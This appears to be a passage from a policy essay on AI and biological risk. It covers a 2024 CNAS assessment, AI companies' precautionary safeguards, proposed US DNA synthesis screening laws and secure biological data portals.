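The House bill went to the Science Committee. Congress was still considering the legislation in mid-September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026), which reported that OpenAI supported it.

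### The 2024 judgement on biological risk

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers examined in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (August 2024) whether AI was making a biological catastrophe more likely, as several politicians and heads of AI companies had warned. They concluded that AI's potential effect was very large but that its effect so far had been "marginal".

Drexel and Withers separate the risk by its source. They think policymakers have underrated the danger of accidents caused by well-intentioned scientists. States have run large biological weapons programs, but these weapons are hard to control and can harm the side that uses them. Terrorists and lone attackers have tried and mostly failed because the work is difficult. AI could matter most for this group if it supplied knowledge that otherwise takes years of laboratory practice to gain.

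Experts disagreed about how much protection that difficulty gives. The less worried pointed to the many practical steps at which an attacker can fail, and to decades of warnings without a major attack. The more worried pointed to experiments in which scientists had built viruses from commercially available materials. Drexel and Withers did not settle the dispute. They named four capabilities for governments to watch:

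- how well general-purpose AI models can guide advanced experiments
- how far automated laboratories, and "cloud labs" that run experiments for customers, reduce the need for hands-on skill
- research on why some people are genetically more susceptible to infectious diseases
- progress in engineering viruses precisely

They recommended stronger screening by cloud labs and makers of custom DNA, regular tests of what AI models can do in biology, research on technical safeguards, and more flexible biodefence spending. In the long term, they would consider licences for a narrow set of biological design tools, but only if those tools began to approach catastrophic capabilities. That condition makes the proposal modest, but the government would have to notice the threshold before developers crossed it.

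### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The word "marginal" describes the AI models of 2023 and early 2024 that were covered by the studies Drexel and Withers cited. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone seeking such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies called the measures precautionary, and neither had shown that a novice could succeed with a model's help. The laboratory obstacles that Drexel and Withers described may therefore still matter a great deal, but their 2024 finding can't be assumed to hold for current models.

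Their call for regular testing has also gained support. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed the data bills and a provision of the proposed FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to use independent evaluators, Reuters reported.

Policy has moved furthest on DNA synthesis screening. A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the physical material, so screening by suppliers works whether the customer learned from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security traces American screening from a voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action. She attributes the momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support for legal requirements, and recent biosecurity incidents.

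The main bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that the requirement would cover every supplier selling to American customers and that auditors would test whether the checks work. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) trace the bill partly to the NSCEB's recommendations and welcome it because the United States still lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

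The executive branch has meanwhile set a new DNA screening policy for the science it funds. Newsroom America listed news of the policy on 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy covers federally funded science and that only Congress can extend it to everyone else. The gap is serious because a person planning harm has little reason to seek federal funding.

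A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers' sales to foreign customers. Hopkins suggests that rules on access to the American market could spread screening abroad, since many suppliers will want to keep their American buyers. Hopkins also warns of congressional gridlock, companies gaining too much influence over their regulators, and rules that fail to keep up with technology. AI design tools make that last problem harder because they can propose sequences unlike any on existing lists of dangerous ones.

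### Opening data and restricting it

Holko and colleagues want researchers to have easier access to biological data, but they acknowledge that the same data could help someone design something harmful. They propose a "compute-to-data" portal, in which an approved researcher sends an algorithm to a secure system that runs it on the data and returns the results, so the data never leaves. Techniques such as differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results, make it hard to learn anything about any one person. The Just Security article proposes three levels of access: open for public information, controlled for verified researchers, and highly restricted for sensitive or proprietary data.

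Holko and colleagues argue that leaving data scattered is no safer, because each weak system gives intruders another point of entry and nobody oversees the whole. They admit that a portal manages the conflict between security and openness without ending it, and that slow vetting could turn the portal into a new bottleneck.

Their design protects patients' privacy and guards against theft better than it guards against misuse. A portal can keep a genetic database from being copied, but a model trained inside it retains information from the data after it leaves, and hiding individual identities does not make dangerous knowledge about a pathogen safe. Preventing misuse depends on other measures they list more briefly, such as vetting users and having experts probe the system for weaknesses. The model assessments and DNA screening that Drexel and Withers recommend would add protection after training,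 when the portal can no longer control how the model is used.

Carol Kuntz, a member of the CNAS task force, argued in a 2024 commentary that outdated rules also hold back American research databases. She wanted Congress to update the laws on medical data and settle who owns records once patients' names are removed, according to CNAS (2024). Chilukuri wants an American biobank modelled on the UK Biobank, which has 500,000 sequenced genomes, but open only to vetted researchers and companies. He contrasts it with China's collection of data by coercing the Uyghur minority and deceiving foreign buyers of genetic tests. The American biobank would require voluntary consent, which would probably make it slower to build.

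Several bills in Congress each address part of the problem. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act calls for cybersecurity frameworks and a public database where agencies may publish their datasets, but it sets no separate rules for data that could aid misuse. The Web of Biological Data Act would have a national laboratory build a single point of access, with a pilot in two years and a full system in five. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) quotes Young as saying that the bill would preserve existing privacy protections and keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting American data. Starks's *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a bipartisan group proposed that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, strengthen protection for biotechnology companies and genomic data. Biotechnology has no critical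 infrastructure designation of its own, so a national data portal could open before the government has decided who is responsible for defending the industry that uses it.
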